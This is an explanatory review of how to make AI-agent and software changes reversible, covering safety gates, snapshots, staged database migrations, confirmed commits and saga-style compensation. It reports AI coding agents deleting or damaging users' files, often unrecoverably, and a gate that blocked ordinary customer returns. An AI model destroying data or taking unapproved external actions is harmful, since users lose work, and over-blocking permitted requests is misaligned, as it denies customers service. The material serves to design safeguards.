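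Reward is also a poor measure of prevented harm because it measures success at the task. It may fall when the gate blocks a harmless return that the customer asked for, and it may not change when the gate blocks a disastrous call in a task the agent was going to fail anyway. The gate blocked 1,745 decisions, 52% because it found no way back and 48% because the call had an outside effect. Nobody labelled these calls as harmful or harmless, so the number of harms prevented and the number of false alarms are unknown. For GPT-OSS 120B in retail, the blocked calls included 150 returns and 103 exchanges, which are ordinary customer requests.

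POLAR can also ask the customer to confirm an action, which might work better for returns than refusing them. Kang and colleagues withheld their comparison of the two policies because the archived results conflicted with the reported ones.

### Simulating the damage with GuardedAct

An action the agent can reverse may still do serious damage before anyone reverses it. *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?* (Cai, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents GuardedAct, a gate that considers both an action's reversibility and its simulated blast radius. It is for applications made up of many small services that call one another. When one fails, a language model proposes a ranked list of repairs from five types of action: restarting a service, draining it (sending it no new work), shifting traffic elsewhere, limiting the rate of requests, and rolling back a configuration.

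GuardedAct tries each repair on a simplified replica of the application. Stand-ins for the services replay the last five minutes of measurements, and the simulator follows the effects of the repair for 60 simulated seconds. It then calculates the blast radius *B* of action *a*:

*B*(*a*) = Σ *w*(*s*) × *p*(*s* | *a*)

The sum covers every service *s* within three dependency steps of the target. The weight *w*(*s*) is the service's traffic on a scale from 0 to 1, and *p*(*s* | *a*) is the fraction of the simulated time the service spends degraded. A service counts as degraded if its slowest responses take over 50% longer than before or its error rate rises by more than 5 percentage points. If a restart degrades the shop's checkout (weight 0.8) for half the simulated time and parcel tracking (weight 0.4) for a quarter of it, *B* is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.5.

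The gate then calculates the rollback confidence, *RC*:

*RC* = 1 − (*B* / *B*max) × (1 − *r*)

*B*max is the largest blast radius among the repairs proposed for the incident, and *r* is a reversibility score for the type of action. GuardedAct runs the repair by itself if *RC* is at least 0.6 and otherwise asks a person. Under the formula, each type of action meets this threshold only up to a certain value of *B*/*B*max.

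| Action | *r* | Largest *B*/*B*max that passes |
|---|---|---|
| Restart | 0.10 | 0.44 |
| Drain | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Shift traffic | 0.30 | 0.57 |
| Limit request rate | 0.45 | 0.73 |
| Roll back configuration | 0.90 | 1 (always passes) |

A configuration rollback never scores below 0.90, so it runs automatically even if the simulation predicts it will take down every service. Cai and colleagues set the *r* values using 30 human-labelled past recoveries. Each value applies to every action of its type, whatever its target or the state of the system.

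The gate also ignores the absolute size of the damage. If the model proposes only one repair, *B* equals *B*max and *RC* equals *r*, so a lone restart scores 0.10 and goes to a person whether it would disturb one minor service or the whole shop. If the model proposes a restart with *B* = 0.5 and a drain with *B* = 1.25, *B*/*B*max for the restart falls to 0.4 and its *RC* rises to 0.64. GuardedAct then runs the restart without asking anyone, although it is no safer than before. GuardedAct also labels each repair as low, medium or high risk by comparing its *B* with 50 past incidents, but the formula doesn't use this label. A fixed upper limit on *B* would prevent the problem.

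Cai and colleagues tested GuardedAct on a sample social network running in 30 containers. They introduced five kinds of fault 100 times each, for 500 trials, and compared GuardedAct with three alternatives: a language model that executed its own repairs directly, a fixed set of rules, and a model limited to the five action types but with no simulation or gate.

| Measure | Direct model | Fixed rules | Five action types only | GuardedAct |
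|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recovered within five minutes | 64.0% | 66.0% | 78.0% | 87.4% |
| Healthy services damaged by the repair | 25.6% | 19.8% | 14.2% | 5.2% |
| Average recovery time | 59.6 s | 60.0 s | 52.6 s | 61.4 s |
| Successful rollbacks after a failed health check | 55% | 62% | 70% | 90% |
| Actions sent to a person | 0% | 0% | 0% | 35% |

Limiting the model to five action types accounted for about half of the reduction in damage, from 25.6% to 14.2%. The rest came with the simulation and the gate, which also sent 35% of actions to people. Cai and colleagues do not say who reviewed those actions or what happened next, so the comparison with the fully automatic methods is not quite even.

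The paper attributes the 90% rollback success rate to the simulation, which it says checks beforehand that a rollback is feasible. But the procedure it describes simulates only the repair, and *r* comes from a list of action types. The rate may be higher partly because the gate holds back actions that are hard to reverse, leaving easier ones in the count. Even so, one in ten rollbacks failed after the action had passed the gate.

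The simulation also can't follow a dependency that is missing from its map, and a repair aimed at the wrong service may look safe and run automatically.

### An unexplained result about the gate

Cai and colleagues also removed parts of GuardedAct to measure what each contributed. Without the gate, recovery fell by 14 to 20 percentage points, depending on the fault. They attribute the drop to risky repairs that went ahead and caused further failures.

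Loosening the gate improved recovery in their test of different thresholds, even though removing it made recovery worse. As they raised the threshold from 0.3 to 0.9, the share of actions sent to people rose from 5% to 80%. Recovery fell from 94% to 65% because more repairs had to wait for a person, and the harm rate fell from 12% to below 2%.

Both results could be true if recovery peaks at a low threshold and drops sharply below it. Recovery would have to fall from 94% at a threshold of 0.3 to about 70% at 0.10, which is the same as having no gate because no action can score below 0.10. But at 0.3 the gate stops only restarts and drains whose blast radius is close to the largest proposed. These make up 5% of actions, so they would have to be extremely damaging to cause such a drop.

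The simpler system's results make this explanation less likely. That system, the model limited to five action types with neither a simulation nor a gate, recovered in 78% of trials. Removing only the gate gives a recovery rate of about 67% to 73%, so keeping the simulation appears to make recovery worse. But removing the gate may have changed something else, such as how the system chose between proposed repairs. Running GuardedAct with a threshold of 0.10 would help settle the question.

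A stricter gate's effect on recovery is uncertain, so adding one may not fix more incidents. The evidence that it reduces damage is more consistent.

### Learning from experience what can be undone

Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error, worked on this problem before language-model agents existed. A robot in training may knock an object out of reach, which stops the experiment until a person puts it back. In *Leave no Trace*, Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017) trained one policy (a learned rule for choosing actions) to do the task and a second to return everything to the starting position. Before each action, the second policy estimates how likely it is to get back afterwards. If the estimate is too low, the action doesn't run and the second policy takes over.

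In a small grid world, raising the required estimate from 0 to 0.4 reduced manual resets by 78% without increasing the number of steps needed to solve the task. In a simulated pushing task, the method needed half as many manual resets as ordinary training to reach the same reward. The estimates can be wrong in situations that are new to the policy, so Eysenbach and colleagues trained several estimators. The strictest version stops an action if any estimator gives a low estimate.

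This evidence is stronger than a declaration in one respect, because the second policy has practised going back. However, it learned partly by getting stuck, which is acceptable in a simulation but not on a bank's payment service.

In *There Is No Turning Back*, Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues (2021) estimate reversibility from the order of events. If recordings show a door open before it is closed about as often as the reverse, the change is reversible. If a vase is always whole first and broken later, breaking it is probably irreversible. They train a neural network to predict which of two shuffled observations came first, then use it to estimate the probability that the old state appears after the new one. The estimate is near 0.5 for reversible changes and near 0 for irreversible ones.

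In one test, an agent had to cross a field to reach a goal, and stepping on the grass spoiled it permanently. Grinsztajn and colleagues first trained the estimator on random walks, then rejected any step with an estimate below 0.2 while the agent learned the task. The agent learned more slowly but never stepped on the grass. In another test, they applied the same kind of filter to random actions. The filtered actions kept a pole balanced on a moving cart apparently indefinitely, while the better of two conventionally trained agents managed 2,801 steps.

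They also prove that the true chance of returning to the old state is at most twice the estimate. An estimate of 0.05 means the chance of return is at most 10%, but an estimate of 0.5 is consistent with any chance from 0 to 100%. The proof therefore supports blocking actions with low estimates, but it does not show that actions with high estimates are safe.

It also applies only to the behaviour in the recordings. If the shop always upgrades its software and never goes back, version 1 always comes before version 2, so the estimator would classify every upgrade as irreversible, even if reinstalling the old version works. Grinsztajn and colleagues recognise this problem and assume that their agents vary their behaviour, an assumption that fits a careful operations team poorly.

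The later paper *When to Ask for Help* (2022) uses an estimate of whether the agent can still get back from its current state to decide when to call a person. In *Learning to Undo*, Sorstkins, Tariq and Bilal (2025) keep a running average of how often the agent returns to a state within a fixed number of steps. They also add an undo that returns the agent to its previous state when an action looks bad. In a toy problem about walking beside a cliff, falls decreased by more than 99.8%, and further tests indicated that most of the benefit came from the undo. But their undo works by resetting the simulated state, and a gate on a production system has to find out whether the executor can restore the previous state at all.

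Some newer systems predict an action's consequences instead of its reversibility. *SeerGuard* (2026) uses a learned model to predict what an agent's next action on a phone will do, so that it can stop unsafe actions before they happen. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (2026) gives agents a simulator that they may use before making an irreversible choice, such as breaking down a door or crawling into an air vent. The agents use it poorly, which is a reason for the gate to run the simulation itself, as GuardedAct does, instead of letting the agent decide whether to run it.

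### When the evidence goes out of date

The system can change between the check and the agent's action, which can make the check's result out of date. Suppose the gate confirms at 10:00 that it has saved the latest version of the shop's configuration file. The agent waits for approval until 10:20, but at 10:15 a colleague changes another setting in the file. Restoring the saved copy would now also erase the colleague's change.

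Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. *Mind the Gap* (2025) studies it in language-model agents, which often read something in one step and act on it in a later one. Its benchmark has 66 tasks in settings such as banking and travel. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a review, reports that three countermeasures together reduced the share of agent runs with these flaws from 12% to 8%. The countermeasures were rewriting the prompt, monitoring the state for changes, and merging the check and the action into one tool.

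Agents are particularly exposed to changes in the system they're acting on because they take time to choose an action. *Atomicity for Agents* (2026) explains that a browser agent may spend several seconds or longer deciding what to click while the web page continues to change. It proposes checking for relevant changes immediately before the click. This shortens the time in which the page can change unnoticed but can't eliminate it, because the browser has no single operation that both checks the page and clicks.

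Some systems, such as Kubernetes, can reject a write if the object has changed since the executor checked it. Kubernetes gives each stored object a version identifier that changes whenever the object does, and the executor can include the identifier it saw during the check in its write. The executor has to include it for this protection to apply, because Kubernetes also accepts some updates without one.

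Terraform applies a similar rule to saved plans. In kansberry's *Question on "Error: Saved plan is stale"*, a discussion on HashiCorp's forum, a reply explains that each plan contains the serial number of the state record it was based on. Terraform won't carry out the plan if the latest record has a different number. kansberry had received this error even though the contents of the record appeared unchanged. A false alarm like this only requires making a new plan. A missed change is more serious, and checking the serial number doesn't detect changes that somebody has made to a machine by hand and that Terraform has not yet recorded.

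Rechecking everything before every action would be slow. *Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics* (2026) proposes that a robot verify every precondition before an irreversible action, but be allowed to try a reversible one unless it knows that a precondition is false. Reaching for a spare part in an empty slot wastes a few seconds, while removing a module from a unit that still has power destroys hardware. Similarly, a software agent could try to read a page using an old address, but would have to confirm that a backup exists before deleting a table. The rule depends on the robot already knowing which actions are reversible.

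Evidence about a way back also has to remain valid after the action. An administrator may change the agent's access after a permission check, and the system may delete a saved copy. If the shop keeps snapshots for 24 hours but watches changes for three days, a check just before the change will find a good snapshot, but that snapshot will be gone if a regression appears on the second day. The gate should confirm that the snapshot will last until the end of the bake time, and the executor should check the permissions again before it starts the undo.

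## Preparing software and data changes so that they can be reversed

When a gate check shows no safe way to reverse a change, the team can often redesign the change to make it reversible. It can split the change into steps that are each reversible, or keep the old version, data or setting until nobody needs it. These methods require time, money or extra work, and most allow reversal only up to a certain point.

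### Two deployments instead of one

Amazon uses two-phase deployment to change the format in which programs store or exchange data. AWS gives the example of a service that must switch its stored data from one text format, XML, to another, JSON. The service runs on many servers, and a deployment updates a few at a time so that the others can keep working.

Suppose a single new version both reads and writes JSON. The first servers to receive it start writing JSON files that the remaining servers can't read. Rolling back doesn't solve the problem, because the JSON files stay in storage and every server returns to a version that can't read them.

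Amazon therefore makes the change in two deployments. In the Prepare phase, every server becomes able to read JSON but still writes XML. In the Activate phase, the servers start writing JSON.

| Version | Reads | Writes | Safe to roll back to |
|---|---|---|---|
| V1, original | XML | XML | |
| V2, Prepare | XML and JSON | XML | V1, because no JSON exists yet |
| V3, Activate | XML and JSON | JSON | V2, because it can read both formats |

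Going from V3 straight to V1 isn't safe, because V1 can't read what V3 wrote. The team would first have to return to V2 and convert every JSON file back to XML. Amazon avoids this by waiting between the two phases, usually for a few days, to make sure it won't need V1 again. An agent could run both deployments within an hour, but that wouldn't shorten the wait, which depends on how long faults in V2 take to appear.

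The same method fixes the heartbeat change described earlier, which lengthened the interval between servers' signals from five seconds to ten. In the Prepare phase, all servers start allowing ten seconds between signals but still send one every five seconds. In the Activate phase, they send one every ten seconds. Rolling back from Activate to Prepare is safe at any moment because every server accepts both intervals.

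The team can also roll the heartbeat change back to the original version, one phase at a time. Once every server has returned to the Prepare version, the servers all send signals every five seconds again, which the original version can handle. The JSON change can't be rolled back that far because the files remain after the version that wrote them is gone.

Both changes depend on every server completing the Prepare phase. Many deployment tools report success once a minimum number of servers are healthy, so a server may still be running V1 when the others start writing JSON. During a protocol change in Amazon's DynamoDB database, the engineer coordinating it checked every server at the end of each phase. When different services read and write the data, Amazon generally updates the readers first when moving forward and the writers first when rolling back.

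The software must still be able to read XML until the team has rewritten every old file as JSON, which is called backfilling. Two-phase deployment therefore requires a second deployment, several days of waiting and some code that handles both formats.

Adding a field may not need two phases. An older version of a program can safely handle records with an extra field if it ignores fields it doesn't recognise and keeps them when it saves a record. If the online shop stored each order as a single document, an old server that didn't keep unrecognised fields could erase the customer's delivery note while updating the order's status.

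### Replacing a database column

The shop's `delivery_note` column was easy to add but hard to remove once customers had used it. Suppose the shop now wants to replace it with two columns, `safe_place` for where to leave the parcel and `courier_message` for anything else. Microsoft's *Advocating for Uptime* (2026) sets out six steps for this kind of change, using the example of splitting a person's name into first and last names. Applied to the shop, they look like this:

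| Step | Change | What the team can return to afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Add the new columns and let them be empty | The original table, by dropping the empty columns |
| 2 | Deploy code that writes to the old and new columns | The original code |
| 3 | Copy existing notes into the new columns | The original code |
| 4 | Deploy code that reads the new columns but still writes to all three | The original code or the step 2 code |
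| 5 | Deploy code that no longer writes to `delivery_note` | The step 4 code; earlier code runs but misses new notes |
| 6 | Drop `delivery_note` | The step 5 code; earlier code fails |

**The original code stops working properly after step 5.** It still runs, but it shows couriers an empty or outdated note for any order that a customer has placed or edited since. No error appears, so the fault is easy to miss. Before rolling back to the original code, the team would have to copy the recent notes into `delivery_note`. After step 6, the original code fails as soon as it queries that column.

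In *Backward compatible database changes*, a guide from the database company PlanetScale, Barnett recommends nearly the same six steps and promises that a team can roll back at any step without data loss or significant disruption. That is true through step 4 but overstated for steps 5 and 6.

The copying in step 3 may also split text incorrectly. Microsoft's sample code splits a name at the first space, and the guide warns that real names are often harder to divide. Free-text delivery notes would be harder still. Until step 6, `delivery_note` holds the customer's exact words, so the team can correct a bad split by copying from it again.

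Writing to both the old and new columns keeps a rollback possible only if the old column receives the right value. Microsoft's sample code for step 2 builds the full name for the old column from the new columns before updating them, so the old column would receive the customer's previous name. The new columns would look correct, and the team would discover the error only when it rolled back to code that reads the old column. Comparing the old and new columns before each further step would catch the error.

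A reader commenting on Microsoft's article pointed out another problem with step 5. If the database requires a value in the old column and has no default, adding new rows may fail once the code stops supplying one. The article's author agreed and preferred letting the column be empty over adding a default value, because a default could hide programs that still depend on the column.

A rollback can also cause errors in the next attempt. Suppose the shop returns to its original code after step 3, and customers continue to edit their notes. The new columns keep the text copied earlier. Microsoft's sample backfill fills only rows where the new column is empty, so a second attempt would skip these rows and leave outdated notes in them. The team would have to clear the new columns or copy every row again.

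Dropping the column needs care even when the current code no longer mentions it, because running programs keep a cached list of the table's columns. GitLab's *Avoiding downtime in migrations* therefore spreads the removal over three releases. The first makes the code ignore the column, the second drops it, and the third removes the instruction to ignore it. GitLab's *Update "Avoiding downtime in migrations" docs* expanded the explanation of the first step after a production incident.

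GitLab's database changes come with a written undo, but the sample undo for a dropped column only adds an empty column with the same name. A gate that only checks whether an undo exists would accept this one, even though it restores none of the data.

Part of this procedure is simple enough to automate. PlanetScale has a bot that recognises the kind of schema change in a proposal and comments with the safe order. Developers have to add a column before deploying code that uses it, and they can remove a column only after deploying code that no longer uses it. A gate could enforce this order on an agent, but it would also need to enforce the waiting time between steps.

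### Keeping the old version available

Reinstalling old code takes time, during which customers may continue to see the fault. In a blue/green deployment, the team leaves the current version running in one environment (blue), installs the new version in another (green), and then redirects customers from blue to green. If something goes wrong, the team can send them back to blue without reinstalling the old code.

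AWS's *Build safe and resilient deployment pipelines for Amazon ECS* describes how Amazon's container service runs the new version (green) alongside the old one (blue). Green first receives only test traffic. Customer traffic then moves to green, while blue keeps running for a bake time that the team sets. During this period, one action sends customers back to blue. Afterwards the service shuts blue down, and rolling back requires starting the old version again. Running both environments roughly doubles the computing cost during the deployment. Replacing servers gradually is cheaper, but rollback is slower from the start.

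How quickly customers return to the previous version also depends on how they are redirected. *Blue/Green Deployments on AWS* (2021), an AWS white paper now kept only for historical reference, compares five methods. Three change the service's record in DNS, the internet's address directory, and get the paper's worst rating for rollback. Customers' devices may store the old address for a while, so some customers still reach the faulty version after the switch back. The two methods that work behind a load balancer, which distributes requests among servers, get the best rating because they avoid this delay.

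Blue/green deployment doesn't reverse changes to data. Both environments need current data, so they usually share a database. Blue can take over again only while it can still use that database. If the shop drops `delivery_note` during the bake time, blue may still be running but will fail when customers return to it. If the environments can't share a database, the team has to copy every change in both directions. AWS advises against blue/green deployment in this case because the copying may add more risk than it removes.

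A feature flag is a setting that turns part of a program on or off. AWS's *Implement change* describes how a team can deploy new code with its feature turned off, turn it on later, and turn it off again if there are problems, without reinstalling anything. The shop could use a flag to hide the delivery notes field within moments.

The notes that customers have already written would stay in the database. A flag that controls the storage format needs the same preparation as Amazon's XML example, so that with the flag off, the program can still read everything it wrote with the flag on. Flags don't double the number of servers, but the old and new code both have to stay in the program and keep working. Turning the flag off is no longer an option once somebody removes the old code or makes a database change that the old code can't handle.

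### Snapshots before the change

Snapshots are useful when the executor can't predict exactly what a command will alter. *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* (Yan, 2025) describes a prototype that copies an agent's working directory before any command that might change it. Copying 250 megabytes increased the time to install a software package from 4.69 to 6.51 seconds. The prototype skips the copy for commands known to be read-only and blocks some destructive commands.

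In Yan's tests, the prototype restored the files after all 20 failed commands. However, it restores the snapshot only if the command reports an error, and deletes it if the command reports success. If an agent deletes the wrong folder without an error, the prototype immediately deletes the snapshot needed to restore it. Keeping the snapshot until the end of the bake time would solve this but use more storage.

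*DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) compares how long various methods take to save and restore an agent's sandbox, an isolated environment where it can run commands. Speed matters because an agent exploring several solutions may return to an earlier state after many of its steps.

| Method | Time to save | Time to restore | Restores files | Restores running programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
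| Copy the directory | 0.1–10 s | 0.1–10 s | Yes | No |
| Save and restart a Docker container | 0.05–10 s | 1–10 s | Yes | No |
| Btrfs or LVM disk snapshot | 0.01–0.1 s | 0.01–1 s | Yes | No |
| Firecracker virtual machine snapshot | 0.2–2 s | 0.12–0.7 s | No | Yes |
| DeltaBox | 0.011 s | 0.002 s | Yes | Yes |

DeltaBox is fast because it saves only what has changed. In the coding tasks that Dong and colleagues measured, an average step changed about 12% of the memory of running programs and 0.005% of the files. To save the files, DeltaBox freezes the layer that holds recent changes and puts an empty one on top. To restore them, it selects an earlier set of layers. It saves a running program by keeping a frozen copy of its process, and restores the program by starting a new process from that copy. DeltaBox saves while the agent waits for the language model's next answer, so saving causes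 no noticeable delay.

DeltaBox restores files and memory together because restoring only one leaves them inconsistent. If the shop's agent restores a configuration file that sets the lookup timeout to 3 seconds, a running service that had loaded a timeout of 8 may keep using it. A check of the file alone would still pass. The executor also has to restart the service or make it reload the file.

These speeds come from sandboxes where one agent works on its own copy. On a busy production database, even a fast restore would erase any work other users had done since the snapshot. Fast snapshots are therefore best suited to preparing and testing a change before it goes live.

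### Deleting without destroying

Instead of deleting data, a program can often keep it and make it look deleted to users. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 public reports of AI coding agents misusing files in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, covering both actual harm and security weaknesses. Of the cases where the report showed whether the damage could be repaired, 40% were unrecoverable, 31% were easy to fix and 29% took substantial effort to fix. People may be more likely to report serious losses, so these figures don't show how often an agent's ordinary mistakes are permanent.

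Many of these agents worked in projects tracked by Git, but Git doesn't protect files outside the project or files it is set to ignore. It also keeps its history in an ordinary folder, which the agent can delete too.

Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system that holds back an agent's changes until the user accepts them. When the agent deletes a file, YoloFS marks it as absent in the agent's view and leaves the original in place. When the agent edits a file, YoloFS gives it a copy to edit. YoloFS also takes a snapshot after each command. The agent can return to these snapshots, but it can't accept or discard the whole session.

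The researchers gave agents 11 tasks in which a command also did hidden damage. The agents could see a list of the changes each command had made, and they noticed and undid the damage in eight tasks. In the other three, the harmful change looked like part of the job, but the user could still reject it because the original files remained untouched. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded 99% of the time, which matched the usual setup, and they interrupted the user less.

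Holding changes back until somebody accepts them works well for files that only the agent needs during its task. It can't show how customers will react to a new version of a shop, because customers see it only after acceptance. The originals are also no longer protected after that, so if a fault appears later, the change has to be reversed another way.

Barnett suggests renaming an unwanted table or column in a live database before deleting it. Any program that still uses the old name will then produce an error, but the data remain, and restoring the name fixes the program. This exposes forgotten uses but may cause an outage. Microsoft warns against withdrawing permission to read an old column because this too may stop a forgotten report or scheduled job from working in production. It recommends first searching the record of recent database queries, the logs and any known reports.

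The two recommendations work well together. The team searches for remaining uses of the column, renames it, waits, and then deletes it. The search may miss a report that runs once a quarter, so the wait should be at least as long as the longest interval between uses. In Barnett's example, the wait is only a few days.

Keeping deleted data also takes up storage, and it protects against mistakes only if the agent can't permanently erase that data. The protection also expires. Railway's 48-hour window for undoing a deletion, for example, would not help a team that noticed the loss after a long weekend.

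### Changes that undo themselves

Some changes can cut off the executor that is supposed to reverse them. An agent that manages a router remotely may block its own connection with a mistaken firewall rule. Even if the agent has saved the old configuration and has permission to restore it, it can no longer send the command.

Network devices deal with this through a confirmed commit, in which the device itself restores the old configuration unless a confirmation arrives in time. Enns (2011), in *NETCONF Protocol*, the internet standard also known as RFC 6241, defines how it works:

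1. The executor prepares a new configuration and asks the device to apply it provisionally.
2. The device applies it and starts a timer, set to ten minutes by default.
3. The executor checks that the device still works and that it can still reach it.
4. If the executor sends a second, confirming commit before the time runs out, the device keeps the configuration. Otherwise it restores the old one.

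The device also restores the old configuration if it restarts or the executor's session ends before the confirmation. An executor that expects to lose its connection briefly can attach a token to the request and use it to confirm from a new session. The executor can also cancel the change before the timer expires.

In an example from Teldat's *Check Commit Confirmation*, a user accidentally deletes the SSH service, which allows remote login, and the device restores it after ten seconds because the user hasn't confirmed the change. An existing connection can survive a change that blocks new ones, so a careful executor opens a second connection before confirming on the first.

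A "confirmed commit" is confusingly named, because it still needs confirmation. The RFC Editor's *RFC Errata* (2013) clarifies this and explains that if an executor sends several in a row and no confirmation follows, the device returns to its state before the first one, which may undo more than the executor's latest change.

An agent can also confirm a pending change by accident. According to Juniper's *Commit the Configuration*, a manual for its network devices, either `commit` or `commit check` will confirm the change. `commit check` normally only checks a configuration for errors, so an agent may run it as a precaution and make the change permanent before testing the connection.

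The time limit needs to suit the check. ManualsLib's *Managing Configuration Sessions*, a router manual, allows between 30 seconds and five minutes. Juniper's *Commit the Candidate Configuration Only After Confirmation Using NETCONF* allows from one second to more than 4 billion seconds. A program can also postpone the rollback indefinitely by repeating its request. An agent that renews the timer without checking the device gets no protection from it while its connection lasts.

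If the limit is too short, the device may undo a good change. Owen (2022), writing on a mailing list for network operators, complained that Juniper's devices beep only after removing changes that somebody forgot to confirm. Owen could easily recover the changes because the device saves up to 49 earlier configurations. These also help when a fault appears after the ten minutes have passed and the change is already permanent.

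A timed reversal can also erase changes that a colleague made while the timer was running, so Enns strongly recommends locking the configuration before editing it. Not every device or setting supports timed reversal. Nokia's devices report support for it when a session opens, so an executor can check first, but they exclude lawful interception settings from the feature.

The same idea could protect a setting in ordinary software. Before the shop's agent raises the lookup timeout to 8 seconds, a separate scheduler could set up a job that waits ten minutes and then restores the timeout to 3 seconds, unless the agent cancels the job. The scheduler has to run somewhere the change can't break, with its own permission to write the setting. It should restore the old value only if the timeout is still 8 seconds. A timer that dropped the `delivery_note` column would be dangerous, because customers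 might already have used the column.

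## Actions whose effects leave the system

A network device can restore its own configuration because it holds both the old and new versions. An online shop can't restore a customer's bank account this way. When the shop charges a card, the bank records the payment, and the shop's database holds only the shop's own record of it. Restoring an earlier snapshot of that database would make matters worse, because the shop would lose its record of the charge while the customer would still have paid.

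An executor can't reliably roll back changes to things it doesn't control. A sent message is already in the recipient's mailbox, readers may have copied a published page, and a courier company may have assigned a driver to a booking. The executor can try to offset such an effect afterwards, or delay the action until it is unlikely to need reversing.

### The saga pattern

In 1987, Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed the saga, a way to cancel a process made up of separate transactions. *SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) describes a saga as a chain of transactions T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ, each paired with a compensating transaction C₁, C₂, …, Cₙ. Each transaction becomes final when it finishes. If Tⱼ fails, the executor runs the compensations for the completed steps in reverse order, from Cⱼ₋₁ back to C₁, because later steps may depend on earlier ones.

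Suppose the shop sells a kettle that it has to order from a supplier.

| Step | Action | Compensation | Result of the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Charge the customer £40 | Refund £40 | Succeeds |
| 2 | Order the kettle from the supplier | Cancel the order | Succeeds |
| 3 | Book a courier | Cancel the booking | Fails, because no courier serves the address |

The executor first tries to cancel the order with the supplier, but the supplier has already packed the kettle and refuses. The executor should still refund the customer's £40, because the customer won't receive the kettle whatever the supplier does. The shop then owns a kettle without a buyer, which a person has to return or resell. If the executor stopped at the failed cancellation, the customer would also have lost £40.

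Continuing after a failed compensation is sometimes wrong. If the kettle had already shipped and the executor couldn't recall it, a refund would leave the customer with both the kettle and the money, so the saga has to specify which compensations depend on others. The shop could also avoid most of this trouble by booking the courier first, since a courier booking is cheap to cancel.

### Finding the compensating call

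In a conventional saga, a programmer writes the chain of steps in advance, but an agent often chooses each step only after seeing the result of the last one.

SagaLLM has a language model plan the steps before any run. In its travel example, the model drafts an itinerary, the user approves it, and the system turns it into a chain of bookings with a cancellation step for each. The system stores confirmation numbers, cancellation deadlines and the dependencies between bookings outside the model's working context, because models lose track of details in long conversations.

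Chang and Geng tested SagaLLM on four scheduling problems about a family dinner and a wedding. In one, an accident near the airport triples travel times at 1:00 p.m. DeepSeek R1's new plan sent a driver to the airport just after 1:00, although the original schedule had the driver arriving there at 12:40. SagaLLM keeps a log of completed actions to prevent such mistakes. The evaluation is weak evidence about compensation because it compares individual examples without giving success rates, and the problems involve no real bookings to cancel.

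Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, build the chain from what the agent has actually done:

1. RAC intercepts every tool call and logs its inputs, result and status.
2. If a call fails, RAC retries it unless the error looks permanent. If that doesn't work, it asks a language model for an alternative tool.
3. If nothing works, RAC goes backward through the log and runs a compensating call for each completed action.
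4. It adds a summary of the failure and the rollback to the agent's context, so that the agent can decide what to do next.

For step 3, RAC needs both the compensating tool and its inputs. A developer can name the tool in the agent's configuration or in an extra field of the original tool's MCP description. Otherwise, RAC uses a language model to identify the tool. RAC takes the inputs from the logged call, such as the confirmation reference that a flight-booking tool returned and that the cancellation tool requires. The developer can also specify how the logged values map to the inputs, or leave this to the language model.

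If RAC finds no compensating tool for an action, it treats the action as having no side effects. Perera and colleagues chose this rule because raising an error whenever a compensating tool is missing would interrupt harmless actions such as printing text. But RAC would also skip a sent e-mail and could then report a complete rollback. Waghmare and Sufi's scheme instead treats an unknown tool as irreversible.

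The published rollback procedure also stops at the first compensation that fails and reports the error to the user. In the kettle example, the supplier's refusal would prevent the refund.

Perera and colleagues extended existing benchmarks with three problems that include unannounced failures. In the hardest, the "Grand Rollback", an agent books flights for three people, the third booking always fails, and the agent must cancel the other two. The table shows how many of three runs succeeded with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

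| Problem | Plain agent | Agent with recovery instructions | SagaLLM | RAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A machine fails temporarily | 0 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| A machine fails permanently | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Grand Rollback | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

With GPT-5.4, a stronger model, all four methods failed every run of the Grand Rollback. Perera and colleagues suspect hallucination. RAC's rollback procedure is ordinary code, but in these tests a language model chose the compensating calls and their inputs. It is unclear whether those choices caused the failures, because the other two problems were also run with hand-written pairs but the Grand Rollback was not.

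The comparison with SagaLLM is also uncertain, because its published code didn't run and Perera and colleagues had to repair it. Without the usual limits, the repaired version performed 34,000 unnecessary compensations on the permanent-failure problem before it stopped, and on a live system these could have been real cancellations.

### Holding effects until the task passes a check

Compensation can't recall an e-mail, so some systems delay sending it. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) treats an agent's whole task as one transaction. Like YoloFS, Cordon holds back the agent's file changes. It also holds the agent's messages and other external actions in an outbox. When the agent finishes, Cordon checks the whole task. If the task passes, Cordon moves the file changes into the real workspace and releases the external actions. If it fails, Cordon discards both.

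Cordon checks the whole task because steps that are reasonable individually can be harmful together. For example, an agent investigating an outage may read a log that contains a secret key, summarise the log, and prepare a message to colleagues based on the summary. Cordon records which results each step used, so it can trace the message back to the key even if the message doesn't contain the key verbatim.

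Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 workflows that each led to a harmful effect. Cordon stopped all 45 before the effect became final. Defences modelled on existing products stopped 14, detected five only afterwards and missed 26. But the workflows contained the kind of multi-step risk that Cordon targets, and each of the nine existing types of defence was tested on only five of them. The test therefore doesn't show how several existing defences would perform together. On ordinary tasks, agents did about as well with Cordon as without it. They scored 90.0% with it and 87.5% without it on one benchmark, and 100% in both cases on another.

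Cordon also undid file changes reliably, restoring the workspace in a median of 4 milliseconds and letting the agent resume its work in all 15 trials. When Git's reset and clean commands were used together instead, the agent could resume in 12 trials. They failed where the agent had changed file permissions.

*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) holds back only some effects. For each tool, a developer writes a short adapter that lists the resources the tool touches and assigns its effects to a class.

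| Class | Example | When it runs | If Atomix cancels the transaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible, possibly at a cost | Hotel booking | Immediately | Runs the compensation |
| Bufferable | Writing a local file | At the end | Discards the change |
| Irreversible | E-mail | At the end | Never sends it |

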